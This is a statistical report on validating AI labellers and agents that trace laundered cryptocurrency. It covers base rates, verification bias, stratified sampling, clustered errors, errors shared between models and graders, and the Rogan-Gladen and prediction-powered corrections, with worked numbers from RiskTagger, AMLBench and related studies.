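The bottom rows understate sensitivity, because the experts saw some risk in one control in ten, whereas accounts far from the theft would rarely be risky. But someone probably chose the number of controls, and that number affects both figures. It is safer to report the rates for flagged accounts and controls separately, and to state the proportion of each behind any total.

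### Precision when one account in 1,000 is illicit

Estimates of how rare laundering is depend on what is counted. *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (2023) describes simulated bank data in which 1 in 1,750 transactions is laundering, and gives a rate of about 1 in 21,000 for two specific patterns found at a large Italian bank. TRM Labs' *TRM's New Crypto Crime Report Shows Illicit Flows Hit a Record* puts the illicit share of attributed blockchain volume at 1.2 percent in 2025, which is a share of money rather than accounts.

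Suppose RiskTagger graded 100,000 accounts, of which 100 were illicit, and made errors at the same rates as in its test. Its sensitivity was 62 out of 67, so it would flag about 93 of the illicit accounts. Its specificity was 45 out of 46, so it would also flag about 2,170 clean ones. Only 4 percent of its flags would be right, yet it would agree with the experts on 97.8 percent of accounts. A labeller that flagged nothing would agree with them on 99.9 percent.

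| Illicit share of accounts | RiskTagger's agreement (risk or no risk) | Agreement if nothing is flagged | Share of RiskTagger's flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% (the test sample) | 94.7% | 40.7% | 98% |
| 10% | 97.3% | 90% | 83% |
| 1% | 97.8% | 99% | 30% |
| 0.1% | 97.8% | 99.9% | 4% |

This is why *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026), which uses data where 0.1 percent of transactions are illicit, doesn't report accuracy. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) uses measures that matter more to investigators, such as the number of alerts per 10,000 transactions. In the example above, RiskTagger would flag about 226 of every 10,000 accounts, and nine of those flags would be correct.

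The 4 percent is very uncertain because it depends on a single false flag among 46 clean accounts. The Wilson interval for the false-positive rate runs from 0.4 to 11.3 percent, so between about 1 and 19 percent of the flags could be right. The exact binomial interval, another standard method, raises that 19 percent to 63 percent, so anyone who reports such a range should name the method.

If a list of exchange addresses had prevented the one false flag, specificity in the sample would have been perfect and every projected flag would have been correct. But even with no false flags among 46 clean accounts, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 6.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, fewer than 2 percent of flags would be correct.

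A bank might use a labeller only on its alerts rather than on thousands of ordinary accounts. Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks, estimates that roughly 70 to 95 percent of alerts are false. If the other 5 to 30 percent were genuine and RiskTagger's error rates still applied, 69 to 95 percent of its flags would be right. The share of transfers marked as relevant varies even more across theft investigations, from 0.7 to 90 percent in the 24 thefts of AMLBench, Fu and colleagues' benchmark. The validation team therefore has to decide which accounts the labeller will be used on before drawing a sample.

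### Accounts that the search never reached

The most serious problem with RiskTagger's sample is what medical researchers call verification bias, which occurs when the result of a test affects who gets the more reliable follow-up test. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, following up only the positive results makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low.

Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an invented example in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. A scan is abnormal in 100 of 500 patients. Of these 100, 75 have a biopsy and 50 turn out to have cancer. Only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans have a biopsy, and five of them have cancer. Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91 percent. But at the rates found by biopsy, there are probably about 67 cancers among all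 100 patients with abnormal scans and about 50 among all 400 with normal scans, so the scan's sensitivity is about 57 percent.

RiskTagger's test has a form of this bias, because the experts checked no accounts that its search never reached. The Bybit dataset, which AMLBench also uses, contains 58,790 Ethereum addresses and comes from *FLOWSHIELD*, a study of laundering detection (Fu, Deppeler and colleagues, 2026). Suppose that all 2,246 accounts that RiskTagger graded are in this dataset and that only 2 percent of the remaining addresses are risky. RiskTagger would then have missed about 1,130 more risky accounts, and its sensitivity would be 50 percent instead of 93.

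Statisticians can correct some verification bias by weighting. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) develops methods that weight each checked patient based on their chance of being checked, so a patient with a one-in-ten chance stands for ten patients. Weighting can't help with accounts that had no chance of being checked, because none of them are in the sample.

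In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) built detectors for risky chatbot behaviour, such as claiming to have emotions, and found that a model's labels matched a human's 92.4 percent of the time. They state that this figure describes their targeted sample, not accuracy across all responses. When they ran the detectors on real conversations, they checked only flagged responses, so they gave no estimate of how many risky responses the detectors missed.

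Bank examiners in the United States look for cases that a bank's alerts miss by testing transactions below the alert threshold as well as above it (BankersOnline, *Standards for effective AML transaction testing*, 2019). The equivalent for a tracer is a random sample of the accounts it never reached.

### Strata, weights and extra checks

The team can divide all the accounts of interest into groups, or strata, and draw a random sample of known size from each. It can then check more accounts in the groups that matter most without distorting the total, because it weights each group by its true size:

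overall rate = sum of (stratum's share of all accounts × rate found in that stratum)

Here is how a team might spend 1,100 expert labels on the Bybit theft, again assuming that RiskTagger's accounts are all among the 58,790.

| Stratum | Accounts | Experts check | Each checked account stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 221 | 110 | 2 |
| Medium | 284 | 142 | 2 |
| Low | 741 | 148 | 5 |
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
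| Never reached | 56,544 | 600 | 94 |

The experts would check ten times as many High accounts as Lin and colleagues' experts did. The last row is the most valuable but the least precise. If the experts found two risky accounts among the 600, the best estimate for the whole stratum would be about 190, with a 95 percent interval from about 50 to 680. RiskTagger's sensitivity could then be between 61 and 89 percent, before allowing for uncertainty in the other rows. Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in medical studies. In their example, finding one missed cancer instead of two raises the corrected sensitivity from 77 to 87 percent.

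A simple random sample would require experts to label many more accounts. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show that the number of labels needed to estimate sensitivity is inversely proportional to prevalence. Estimating a sensitivity of about 90 percent to within five percentage points takes roughly 138 illicit accounts. If one account in 1,000 is illicit, the experts would have to label about 138,000 accounts to find that many. Estimating an overall agreement of 90 percent with the same precision takes only 138 accounts of any kind, which may be one reason researchers report agreement so often.

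The team can use fewer labels by sampling more heavily where mistakes are likely. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) divide items into strata, favour items within each stratum whose model scores suggest an error, and give those items less weight to correct for the oversampling. In a test on handwritten digits, 100 labels chosen this way were about as informative as 900 chosen at random. The gain was usually much smaller, and favouring likely errors without using strata worked slightly better on one dataset and clearly better on another.

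Accounts whose laundering labels are likely to be wrong include those that get a different grade when the model runs again, those with only tiny transfers, and Medium accounts, half of which the Bybit experts graded High. Checking only these accounts would give every other account no chance of selection, so weighting would fail again. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a compromise that selects items by their predicted chance of error but mixes in 10 percent uniform sampling.

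Adding risky accounts to the sample may also change how the experts label. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) explains that people answer "negative" more often when positives are rare, so they miss more positives. When positives are common, the bias reverses. The team should shuffle all the strata into one queue and hide which stratum each account came from. This won't remove the bias, but it will stop the experts from expecting every account in a batch to be clean.

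### Why one theft is not enough

In Fu and colleagues' results for AMLBench, the agent's precision on the transfers it submitted was 94 percent for the Bybit theft but 8 percent for the Bitpoint theft. If we pool all 13,631 submitted transfers and treat them as independent, precision is 88 percent, plus or minus half a point. If we treat each theft as one observation, average precision is 81 percent, with an interval from 69 to 93. The averages differ because pooling gives more weight to thefts with many submitted transfers. The second interval is the better guide to how the agent will do on the next theft.

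*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for this situation. Score each account 1 if the model matches the experts and 0 if not. Then:

clustered standard error = √(ordinary standard error² + sum of pair products / n²)

For two accounts from the same theft, the pair product is the first account's score minus the average score, multiplied by the same difference for the second account. The sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. If accounts from the same theft tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

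The formula doesn't work with a single theft, because you can't estimate how much thefts vary from just one. For RiskTagger's 113 accounts, it would shrink the standard error from 3.5 percentage points to 0.3, but only because the distances from the average cancel out.

A few thefts aren't enough either. *GYROval* (2026) cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters for this kind of standard error. When there are fewer clusters, the standard error tends to be too small. One alternative is to resample whole thefts many times and see how much the result changes, as the software package in *evalci* (2026) does with clusters of test questions. Another is to model each cluster as having its own success rate, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) does. Both methods still need a reasonable variety of thefts.

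Links between accounts can also inflate validation scores if developers tune a labeller on some accounts from a theft and validate it on others. *Who Sent It or How It Moved?* (Uddin, 2026) shows how large this effect can be on Elliptic2, a dataset of Bitcoin transaction groups. A lookup of how often a group's senders had sent funds to suspicious groups in the training data scored 0.954, where 1 means ranking every suspicious group first. A trained model with 456 features scored 0.975. When Uddin removed from the test any senders that appeared in the training data, except some very busy ones, the trained model's score fell to 0.746, and the score of a model with no information about the senders fell from 0.619 to 0.186.

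Uddin found almost no such shortcut in Elliptic++, a related dataset in which most test transactions share no sender with the training data. The risk therefore depends on how often the same parties recur. For a laundering labeller, the safest rule is to use each theft for either development or validation, but not both, and to check whether the same laundering services appear in both sets.

### How many accounts to label

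Suppose a team wants to show that a labeller wrongly flags at most 0.1 percent of clean accounts. If the true rate were exactly 0.1 percent, the chance of seeing no false flags among n clean accounts would be 0.999 to the power n. That chance falls to 5 percent at n = 2,995, so the team needs about 3,000 clean accounts with no false flags. With one false flag, it would need about 4,700.

The experts don't have to examine all 3,000 accounts. The team can run the labeller on a random sample from the population and ask the experts to check only the accounts it flags, since an unflagged account can't be a false flag. The few launderers in the sample would hardly affect the count of clean accounts. This shortcut doesn't measure misses, so the team still needs expert labels for unflagged accounts.

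Even a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent may be too high. At that rate, if one account in 1,000 is illicit and sensitivity is 93 percent, about half of the flags would be correct. For nine in ten flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.01 percent, and showing that would require testing about 29,000 clean accounts with no false flags.

The same arithmetic applies to checks of a dataset's labels. For *FLOWSHIELD*, Fu and colleagues audited 200 laundering and 200 normal transactions on each of two blockchains and found no errors. But finding no errors in 200 "normal" labels is compatible with an error rate of up to 1.5 percent. The Ethereum data contains about 2.4 million normal transfers, so as many as 36,000 could be mislabelled, compared with about 200,000 that the dataset marks as laundering.

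Testing overall agreement takes fewer accounts. With a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, a team needs about 520 to 584 accounts, depending on the approximation, to have an 80 percent chance of showing that agreement is above 80 percent when it is truly 84 percent. With 113 accounts, that chance would be only about one in four. A two-sided test needs about 750 accounts for the same 80 percent chance.

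These numbers treat the accounts as independent. For accounts from the same thefts, the team should multiply them by the design effect, a standard correction from survey research that *GYROval* also uses:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (accounts per theft − 1)

Here ρ measures how similar the results are within a theft, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical results. Nobody has published ρ for laundering labels. The table assumes a ρ of 0.05 and starts from 584 independent accounts.

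| Accounts per theft | Design effect | Accounts needed | Thefts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 584 | 584 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 847 | 85 |
| 50 | 3.45 | 2,015 | 41 |
| 200 | 10.95 | 6,395 | 32 |

Labelling more accounts per theft soon stops helping, and the team would need at least about 30 thefts however many accounts it labelled from each. The 82 thefts that Wu and colleagues collected for AMLGuard would be enough if the team labelled about 11 accounts from each. But if agreement varied between thefts as much as the AMLBench agent's precision did, ρ would be closer to 0.5, and the team would need almost 300 thefts. A pilot with a few accounts from each of 20 or 30 thefts would roughly estimate ρ before the team pays for the full study.

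## What do label errors do to an AI system's score, and can expert labels correct it?

How much wrong labels in the answer key distort a system's score depends partly on how many there are, but more on whether the system makes the same mistakes as the labeller.

### Random errors shrink the gap between systems

Suppose a key sorts accounts into "laundering" and "clean", gets 84 percent of them right, and makes its errors at random. A perfect system disagrees with the key wherever the key is wrong, so it scores 84. An imperfect system gains a point when it and the key are both right, but also when both are wrong, because with only two categories two wrong answers always match:

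score = 0.84 × true accuracy + 0.16 × (1 − true accuracy)

A system that is right 95 percent of the time scores 80.6, and one that is right 90 percent of the time scores 77.2. Label errors make both systems look much worse than they are and shrink the gap between them from 5 points to 3.4.

Smaller gaps take more accounts to detect. If the team tests each system on its own set of accounts, it needs about 430 accounts per system with a perfect key to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With this key it needs about 2,260, roughly five times as many. If the team tests both systems on the same accounts, this key requires only about 2.2 times as many accounts as a perfect one, because the key doesn't affect how often the two systems disagree with each other.

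Random errors are the mild case. They make the test less sensitive, but with enough accounts the better system still comes out ahead.

### Shared errors can reverse the ranking

If the system under test is a copy of the labeller, it scores 100 even though it is right only 84 percent of the time. It therefore ranks above a perfect system, which still scores 84. The last column of this table covers systems that are wrong only where the labeller is also wrong.

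| True accuracy | Score if errors are unrelated to the labeller's | Score if the labeller makes all the same errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.0 | 84 |
| 95% | 80.6 | 89 |
| 90% | 77.2 | 94 |
| 84% (a copy of the labeller) | – | 100 |

The last column ranks the systems in exactly the wrong order. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this always happens when there are two categories and every system tested is right wherever the labeller is right. They also used GPT-4 to label MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, and 84 percent of its labels were correct. These labels badly distorted the ranking of imaginary models created by correcting some of Claude Sonnet's mistakes. Labels from Llama 3 70B, which were 79 percent accurate, also scrambled the ranking of ten real leading models.

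Even when percent agreement is high, scores can be biased and systems can be ranked in the wrong order. Dorner and colleagues show that 84 percent agreement is compatible with a bias of up to 16 points in either direction. Without further assumptions, this level of agreement guarantees the right order only for systems whose true scores differ by more than 32 points. To guarantee the order of systems two points apart, agreement would have to be above 99 percent.

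Most systems share only some of the labeller's errors, but that can be enough. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models are both wrong:

share both get wrong = e₁e₂ + r × √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

Here e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates, and r is the correlation between the errors, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose the errors of the system that is right 90 percent of the time have a correlation of 0.25 with the labeller's. The system and the labeller are then both wrong on 4.3 percent of accounts, compared with 1.6 percent if their errors were unrelated, and the system's score rises from 77.2 to 82.7. That is close to the score of a perfect system, and higher than the score of the 95 percent system if that system's errors are unrelated to the labeller's.

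### Evidence that models share their mistakes

A correlation of 0.25 between two models' errors is realistic. Gorbett and colleagues found about that much when they had 15 open-weight models judge the same true and false statements from five datasets. After they adjusted for the models' tendency to say yes, a pair of models both accepted 13.3 percent of the false statements. For some pairs, up to 37 percent of the statements that both accepted were false.

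Choosing a labeller from a different model family than the system under test may only partly reduce the errors they share. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, the correlation between errors fell from 0.36 within a family to 0.26 across families, but the share of false statements that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another kind of probe, that share rose slightly.

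The formula shows why changing model families helps so little. If two labellers are each wrong on 16 percent of items, reducing the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share of items both get wrong from 7.4 to 6.1 percent. That share would be 2.6 percent if their errors were unrelated. A more accurate labeller may therefore be a better choice than one from another company.

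However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which compared hundreds of models, found that two models often gave the same wrong answer, especially when both were accurate. Two Llama models agreed on 97 percent of the questions both got wrong, which is easy to explain because they share a base. But a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9 percent of such questions, with no publicly stated connection between them. Gorbett and colleagues cite *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) as also finding that more capable models make more correlated errors.

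Adding models to a panel also helps less than their number suggests. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine leading models, acting as graders, supplied only about two votes' worth of independent information. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, found a similar lack of variety in reviews of 82 scientific papers. Two AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped 21 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for two human reviewers. Many of the shared criticisms may have been correct, so the overlap is stronger evidence that the models think alike than that they make the same mistakes.

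Language models used as graders also tend to give their own outputs higher scores, as Gorbett and colleagues note from earlier research. Nobody has measured this for laundering labels. But RiskTagger's labels come from Qwen3-Max, so using them as an answer key could give an unfair advantage to a tracer built on a Qwen model.

This kind of overlap can enter an answer key unintentionally. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of the 54 test items for code quality, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. The study's agents and grader all came from one model family. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with a model.

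### Working backwards from the error rates

If experts label a sample of the items, the team can estimate how often the labeller is wrong and adjust for those errors. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard method in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models. The method works for any yes-or-no rate, such as the share of accounts that are laundering money or the share of a system's answers that are right.

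Let θ be the true rate and p the rate that the model reports. The model's positives consist of true positives that it catches and negatives that it wrongly flags:

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator is Youden's J, the share of a true difference that remains in the model's labels. With sensitivity and specificity both at 84 percent, J is 0.68, so the five-point gap shrank to 3.4. When J is zero, the labels contain no information about the true rate, so no correction is possible.

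The correction also makes the result less certain, because dividing by J enlarges every random error in the numerator. Its standard error is approximately:

√(p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁) / J

Here n is the number of items that only the model labels, q₁ is sensitivity and q₀ is specificity. The calibration set contains m₁ items that the experts call positive and m₀ that they call negative. Lee and colleagues build a 95 percent interval from this, with minor adjustments for small samples.

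Labelling more items with the model shrinks only the first term. The other two depend on the calibration set, so the number of expert labels soon limits the precision of the estimate. Lee and colleagues simulated a grader with 90 percent sensitivity and 70 percent specificity, using 1,000 test items and 200 calibration items. Their corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95 percent of the time, while ordinary intervals around the raw rate almost never did, except at a few values of the true rate. But the corrected intervals were wide. For a true rate of 50 percent, the formula gives a margin of about ten percentage points either way.

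Dividing the calibration items well between the two kinds can narrow the interval. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot with about ten items of each kind, then more labels for whichever kind contributes more uncertainty. For a rare category such as laundering, the clean accounts often contribute more, since they vastly outnumber the laundering accounts.

Lee and colleagues also tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. Language models graded the same pairs of answers, and the researchers checked how often the grades ranked six chatbots in exactly the same order as the human votes.

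| Grader | Right order from raw grades | Right order after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 with a larger calibration set | 61% | 75% |

Calibration used 10 percent of the human votes in the first three rows and 40 percent in the last, which left fewer pairs for the test. GPT-4.1's raw grades were already good enough that correcting them from a small calibration set made the ranking worse.

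### Correcting RiskTagger's High grade

RiskTagger graded 11 of its 113 test accounts High, or 9.7 percent. For that grade, its sensitivity was 58.8 percent (10 of 17 accounts) and its specificity 99.0 percent (95 of 96). J is 0.578, so the corrected rate is:

(0.0973 + 0.9896 − 1) / 0.578 = 15.0 percent

The experts graded 17 of the 113 accounts High, which is also 15.0 percent. The formula uses error rates calculated from the same 113 accounts, so it has to return the experts' own rate. The match therefore doesn't show that the correction works or that the experts were right.

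The correction is useful for accounts that the experts have not labelled. Lin and colleagues report 221 High accounts among the 2,246 in their dataset, or 9.8 percent. The correction raises this to 15.2 percent, or about 340 accounts. The 95 percent interval is wide, from roughly 8 to 23 percent, mainly because sensitivity was estimated from only 17 accounts. Even this interval assumes that the accounts are independent.

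The correction also doesn't identify which accounts RiskTagger missed. It can improve a statistic about the dataset, but it doesn't fix the labels.

Applying the same error rates to another theft would be riskier, since nobody knows whether they hold there. The formula can also give a negative rate when positives are rare. This would happen if RiskTagger graded fewer than 1.04 percent of accounts High, because 1.04 percent is its false-positive rate in the test. Lee and colleagues round such results up to zero.

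A team can correct all four grades together by using the whole table of errors, as Lee and colleagues show with six simulated grades. The team needs enough expert labels in every grade to estimate each row of the table, but RiskTagger's test had only 12 accounts that the experts graded Medium.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to combine the two kinds of labels is prediction-powered inference, or PPI. It skips sensitivity and specificity and measures the model's average error directly:

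PPI estimate = model's rate on the large set − (model's rate − experts' rate) on the calibration set

Suppose the model's labels give 30 percent on the large set. On the calibration set, the model's labels give 28 percent and the experts' labels give 25 percent. PPI subtracts this three-point difference from the 30 percent, which gives 27 percent.

A refined version, PPI++, starts from the experts' rate instead:

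PPI++ estimate = experts' rate on the calibration set + λ × (model's rate on the large set − model's rate on the calibration set)

The term in brackets shows whether the calibration set happened to contain unusually few or many positives, and the weight λ sets how much to adjust for that. At λ = 1 the formula is ordinary PPI, and at λ = 0 it leaves out the model's labels. The method picks the λ that gives the least uncertainty, so a poor labeller gets little weight. With the Rogan-Gladen correction, by contrast, J shrinks as the labeller gets worse, and the correction amplifies the noise more.

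Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with two categories and large samples, PPI++ is at least as precise as the alternatives they consider. Ordinary PPI comes next and Rogan-Gladen last. Fitting the true rate and the error rates together by maximum likelihood is as precise as PPI++. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses this joint fit and also allows the grader's reliability to differ between groups of outputs.

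The differences are large for a grader with 84 percent sensitivity and specificity. This table, calculated with the formulas from Chen and colleagues, shows how many expert labels are needed to estimate a system's score to within five points at 95 percent confidence, even with unlimited free model labels.

| System's true score | Experts alone | Rogan-Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 384 | 447 | 246 | 207 |
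| 90% | 138 | 447 | 221 | 106 |
| 95% | 73 | 447 | 214 | 63 |

In every row, the Rogan-Gladen correction needs more expert labels than using expert labels alone. Lee and colleagues show that if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85.4 percent before the correction can beat expert labels alone, so a labeller at 84 percent falls just short. Just above that threshold, the correction helps only when the true score is near 50 percent. On Chatbot Arena comparisons, none of the seven graders they tested was accurate enough, although the strongest, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came close. On an easier benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

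Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as graders and J between 0.14 and 0.46. The average 90 percent interval was 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen, which is nearly useless, and 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++. But by the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human labels in each calibration set would have given an interval about 23 to 26 points wide on their own. PPI++ limited how much these weak graders widened the interval, but their labels don't seem to have added anything to the human ones.

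Rogan-Gladen has an important advantage over PPI and PPI++ when the share of laundering accounts differs between the calibration set and the population. Suppose 10 percent of the population is laundering, but the team makes it half of the calibration set to get plenty of examples. A labeller with 84 percent sensitivity and specificity flags 22.8 percent of the population. On the calibration set its misses and false alarms cancel out, so PPI has no average error to subtract and returns 22.8 percent. PPI++, with λ chosen on the calibration set, returns 31.5 percent. Rogan-Gladen returns the correct 10 percent because it uses the calibration set only to estimate the error rates within each category.

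Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan-Gladen for this reason. However, a team that knows how it sampled the calibration accounts can weight them to match the population and then use PPI++. Rogan-Gladen's advantage matters most when the mix of accounts changes in a way nobody has recorded, such as between one theft and the next.

### The most an expert label can be worth

However many items a model labels, the saving in expert labels has a ceiling. Dorner and colleagues show that it depends on the correlation r between the model's verdicts and the experts':

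value of one expert label = 1 / (1 − r²)

With balanced classes, 84 percent agreement and equal error rates in both directions, r is 0.68. Adding model labels then makes each expert label worth at most 1.86 expert labels used alone, so 100 expert labels plus a million model labels are about as informative as 186 expert labels. This reduces the number of expert labels needed by slightly less than half. The benefit is smaller for good systems. In the table above, each expert label is worth 1.3 at a true score of 90 percent and 1.2 at 95 percent.

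Dorner and colleagues' main result is that when a grader is no more accurate than the system it grades, no method of this kind can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. To see why, suppose a system fails on 5 percent of items and the grader is wrong about 5 percent of all items. The most useful grader with that error rate catches every failure, and all its errors are false alarms. It then raises one false alarm for every real failure, so only half the failures it reports are real, and experts still have to find out which ones.

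In their experiments on MMLU and the MT-Bench chatbot comparisons, savings of more than half were rare and occurred only when the best models of the time graded much weaker ones. Better models won't remove this limit, because the systems that people most want to test improve as well. The labeller saves the least when it is used to test a new tracer that might outperform it.

### Calibrating on one system and correcting another

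Expert labels are expensive, so a team comparing two systems may want to measure a grader's error rates on one system and reuse them for the other. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can give badly wrong results.

The test used 1,290 mathematics and 717 biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered them. Two larger models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, then read the reasoning with the final answer removed and judged whether it led to the correct answer. The benchmark's answer key served as the ground truth. Fiedler set aside a third of the questions for calibration and tested on the rest.

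In the shared version, Fiedler measured the grader's error rates on Qwen's answers and applied them to both models, as if Qwen were an established system and Gemma 3 a new one with no expert labels. The separate version used each model's own error rates, which takes twice as many labels. PPI++ used both models' answers to half of the calibration questions, so it needed as many labels as the shared version. The results are Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in percentage points.

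| Subject and grader | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen | True lead | Raw grades | Shared Rogan-Gladen | Separate Rogan-Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |

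In biology, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points better, but the shared correction with Mistral Large put it 33 points behind. The 95 percent interval ran from 19 to 49 points behind, so a reader would have had no reason to doubt the result.

This happened because the grader, Mistral Large, accepted 99 percent of Qwen's correct answers in biology but only 75 percent of Gemma 3's. Some of these rejections may have been fair, since the grader assessed the reasoning and a model can reach the right answer by poor reasoning. But the aim was to estimate how often each model was right, so rejecting a correct answer was still an error.

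Sharing could not have fixed the sign. When both systems use the same error rates, the specificity terms cancel and only a division is left:

corrected difference = raw difference / J

The raw grades favoured the wrong model by 12.7 points. Dividing that gap by 0.38 could not reverse the ranking, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign. It only made the wrong model's apparent lead about 2.6 times as large.

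Fiedler also derives the error that sharing introduces into the newcomer's own score, for large calibration sets:

error = (θ × difference in J − difference in specificity) / J of the established system

Here θ is the newcomer's true score, and each difference is the newcomer's value minus the established system's. For Mistral Large in maths, the formula gives −5.4 points, which accounts for most of the actual error of −7.3.

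Using separate error rates avoided the confident mistake in biology, but the intervals were too wide to be useful. With Mistral Large, the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overestimated its lead by about ten points, seemingly largely because of how the questions were split. The published error rates are consistent with a calibration set in which Gemma 3 answered 193 of 239 questions correctly and Qwen 163, a lead of 12.6 points by chance. The graders were too weak on Gemma 3's answers to help PPI++ adjust for this, as a good grader would have.

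Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference in J between systems, with intervals for both. In biology these would have given a clear warning, because J was close to zero for Gemma 3 and the intervals for the difference were far from zero. In maths they would not have been enough, because the intervals for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction still placed Gemma 3 behind with high confidence when the two models were practically tied. A low J or a large difference is a good reason to distrust a comparison, but a comparison that passes both checks can still be wrong.

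### When sharing is safe

Lee and colleagues prove that one calibration set can serve for different test sets, assuming the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The share of correct answers can change from one test set to the next, but the chance of accepting a correct answer must not depend on which system wrote it. They acknowledge that differences in length or style could break this assumption, and suggest measuring error rates separately for, say, short and long answers. The assumption was false in Fiedler's biology test, so that result is consistent with the proof.

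Errors shared with the system also break the assumption when the answer key is fixed, even though its labels exist before anyone tests a system and can't depend on how an answer is written. The system with 90 percent accuracy from the earlier example scored 82.7 because its errors were correlated with the labeller's. If a team corrects that score using the labeller's overall sensitivity and specificity of 84 percent, it gets 98.1 percent. The same correction gives the 95 percent system, whose errors are unrelated to the labeller's, its true score of 95 percent. The correction therefore moves the two scores further apart but leaves them in the wrong order.

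The solution is to share the expert labels across systems instead of the error rates. Once experts have labelled a random sample of accounts, the team can run every system on those accounts and see how often the answer key wrongly marks each one right or wrong. PPI++ can then correct each system's score separately. A new system needs no new expert labels as long as its developers have not seen the old ones, because the right label for an account is the same whichever system is under test. This doesn't work for written explanations or traced paths that a grader judges directly, because experts have to read each new system's output to measure how often the grader is wrong about it.

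## Can AI tracing be graded without trusting a labeller?

RiskTagger's 84.1 percent depends on two people's opinions of 113 accounts. In two benchmarks from autumn 2026, an AI agent traces stolen funds and is scored on the transfers it reports, so nobody has to grade accounts. AMLBench compares those transfers with labels from earlier studies, while ABF-Bench uses a program to check them against the ledger. The ledger check removes the labeller only from the part of the task where the ledger contains the answer.

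### AMLBench's three averages

AMLBench covers 24 incidents from 2018 to 2025, with 5.05 million transfers. The agent starts each case with 1 to 93 known transfers. It can look up an account's history, list everything that happened in one transaction, or ask for possible swaps and splits. It decides where to look next and when to stop, then submits the transfers it considers part of the case.

Fu and colleagues ran their agent with GPT-6 Astra once on each case and reported these averages:

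- Precision was 80.8 percent. This is the share of submitted transfers that the annotations mark as laundering.
- Recall was 59.7 percent. This is the share of annotated transfers that the agent submitted.
- Query coverage was 84.7 percent. This is the share of annotated transfers that appeared anywhere in the responses to the agent's queries.

Query coverage is close to RiskTagger's 84.1 percent only by coincidence, and it doesn't measure agreement with experts. A transfer counts as covered if the agent's queries returned it, even if the agent ignored it, so an agent that downloaded every record would score 100 percent. In the BadgerDAO case, the agent's queries returned all 189 annotated transfers, but it submitted only six transfers, and the only correct one was the clue it had started with.

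| Case | Annotated transfers | Query coverage | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadgerDAO | 189 | 100% | 0.5% | 16.7% |
| ATO | 51 | 100% | 100% | 15.3% |
| Lendf.Me | 529 | 100% | 63.5% | 99.4% |
| Vulcan Forged | 1,090 | 100% | 65.3% | 100% |
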